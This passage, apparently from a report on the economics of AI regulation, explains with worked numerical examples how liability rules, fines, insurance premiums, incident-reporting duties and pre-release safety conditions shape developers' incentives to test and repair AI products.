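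This limit helps explain why, in Chen and Hua's model of AI products, charging a firm more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can curb excessive autonomy. The extra charge partly makes up for what the firm will never pay after a catastrophe. Suppose each extra hour of autonomous driving causes an average of $1 of ordinary harm and 50 cents of extreme harm. Charging the firm $1.50 for every dollar of ordinary harm would make it bear the full cost of that hour. The charge also rewards research that reduces both kinds of risk. It does not properly reward research aimed only at the extreme risk, because that research does not change the number of ordinary accidents or the firm's bill for them.

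In the later version of their paper in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability when research targets that risk. This matters for AI developers because work to prevent loss of control or a biological attack may do little to reduce everyday complaints.

Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that making companies pay for harm without proof of carelessness works better than a negligence rule when three conditions hold: the company can prevent harm most cheaply, users have little ability or incentive to do so, and the remaining injuries are separate events that insurance can cover. Individual robot accidents might meet the third condition, but a model's attack on thousands of computer systems at once would not, because all the claims would arrive together.

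### Fines, insurance, reporting duties and release conditions

A liability rule's effect on prevention depends on what triggers the payment. Suppose a fault in a model would cause $10 million of harm a week, and the developer normally pays for a tenth of it. Repair takes four weeks, or one week if the developer spends an extra $5 million. Testing costs $1.2 million and cuts the chance of the fault from 20% to 10%.

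| Rule | Does the developer test? | Time to repair | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | No | 4 weeks | $8.0 million |
| $5 million fine for taking over a week | No | 1 week | $3.0 million |
| $10 million fine for any failure | Yes | 4 weeks | $5.2 million |
| Required test before release | Yes | 4 weeks | $5.2 million |
| Developer pays for all the harm | Yes | 1 week | $2.7 million |

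A fine for slow repair works very well here because three-quarters of the harm happens after the first week. If all $40 million of harm happened on the first day, faster repair would prevent none of it, while the test would still save $4 million on average. Repair deadlines suit a chatbot that keeps giving bad advice, but they are a poor way to deal with stolen data, sexualised images or an open-weight model that helps attackers.

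Making the developer pay for all the harm gives the best result because it rewards testing and fast repair in proportion to the harm each prevents. But this works only if victims can find out what happened and win their cases, and if the developer has enough money to pay them. Otherwise, a regulator may need to combine several cruder rules.

Insurance can encourage or discourage prevention, depending on how insurers set premiums. Suppose a failure would cost a developer $15 million, and a $1.2 million test would cut the annual chance of failure from 20% to 10%. The fair annual premium would fall from $3 million to $1.5 million, so the test is worth buying if the insurer checks for it and lowers the premium to match. The developer loses that reason to test if the insurer charges $3 million either way. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) therefore recommends tying premiums to safety standards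 and certification, and suggests that governments could make insurance compulsory.

Insurers lack the data to do this well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they need detailed records of how models behave, because past claims are a poor guide to systems that change quickly. As an early workaround, it cites the voice company ElevenLabs, which began offering an insured AI agent in February 2026 after the agent had undergone simulated attacks to measure its risks. The paper also proposes that developers charge for each use and add a premium that rises when the AI's work is harder to check. If customers wouldn't pay the premium, the developer should improve the model before expanding its use.

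*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the precedent of nuclear liability law to AI disasters. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but caps what they owe. This arrangement gets victims paid faster and gives insurers a reason to inspect plants. But the cap leaves operators with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, so nuclear safety also depends on licences and inspectors.

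Requiring companies to report incidents can speed up repair and encourage prevention by making failures more embarrassing, as public disclosure of software flaws seems to do. But if the duty begins only when a company learns of an incident, it can discourage the company from looking for incidents. Suppose better monitoring would reveal ten more incidents a year, and each report costs $300,000 in staff time, legal advice and bad publicity. The company would save $3 million a year by not installing the monitoring. Regulators can avoid this by requiring the monitoring, or by limiting how plaintiffs can use the reports in court, much as Rule 407 limits their use of repairs as evidence.

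**Release conditions.** Rules that take effect only after release can weaken a company's research into possible harms. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is dangerous. Investigating more lowers the chance that development will succeed. A regulator can also investigate, but only once the product is on the market. The regulator can fine the firm or ban the product if it has evidence of harm, and may also be able to ban the product without evidence.

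Figueroa and colleagues found that when fines, bans and investigation budgets lead the regulator to make the best decisions after release, the firm does no early research. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, so the only result of discovering a danger is a fine for the firm. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, but the fine for a known danger takes all the firm's profit, so the firm gains nothing from research.

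Suppose a product would earn $100 million, and early research reduces its chance of working from 80% to 70%. The research would reveal a harm that brings a $30 million fine. If the regulator allows unresearched products, the firm expects $80 million without research and $49 million with it. If an unresearched product has a 50% chance of a ban, the firm expects only $40 million without research, so it does the research.

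The model applies to products that the maker can't easily change after discovering the harm, so it fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. It also assumes that the firm publishes whatever it finds, which AI developers often don't do. For weights that nobody can recall, the model supports requiring evidence of safety before release, with penalties low enough that an honest developer can still profit from looking for dangers.
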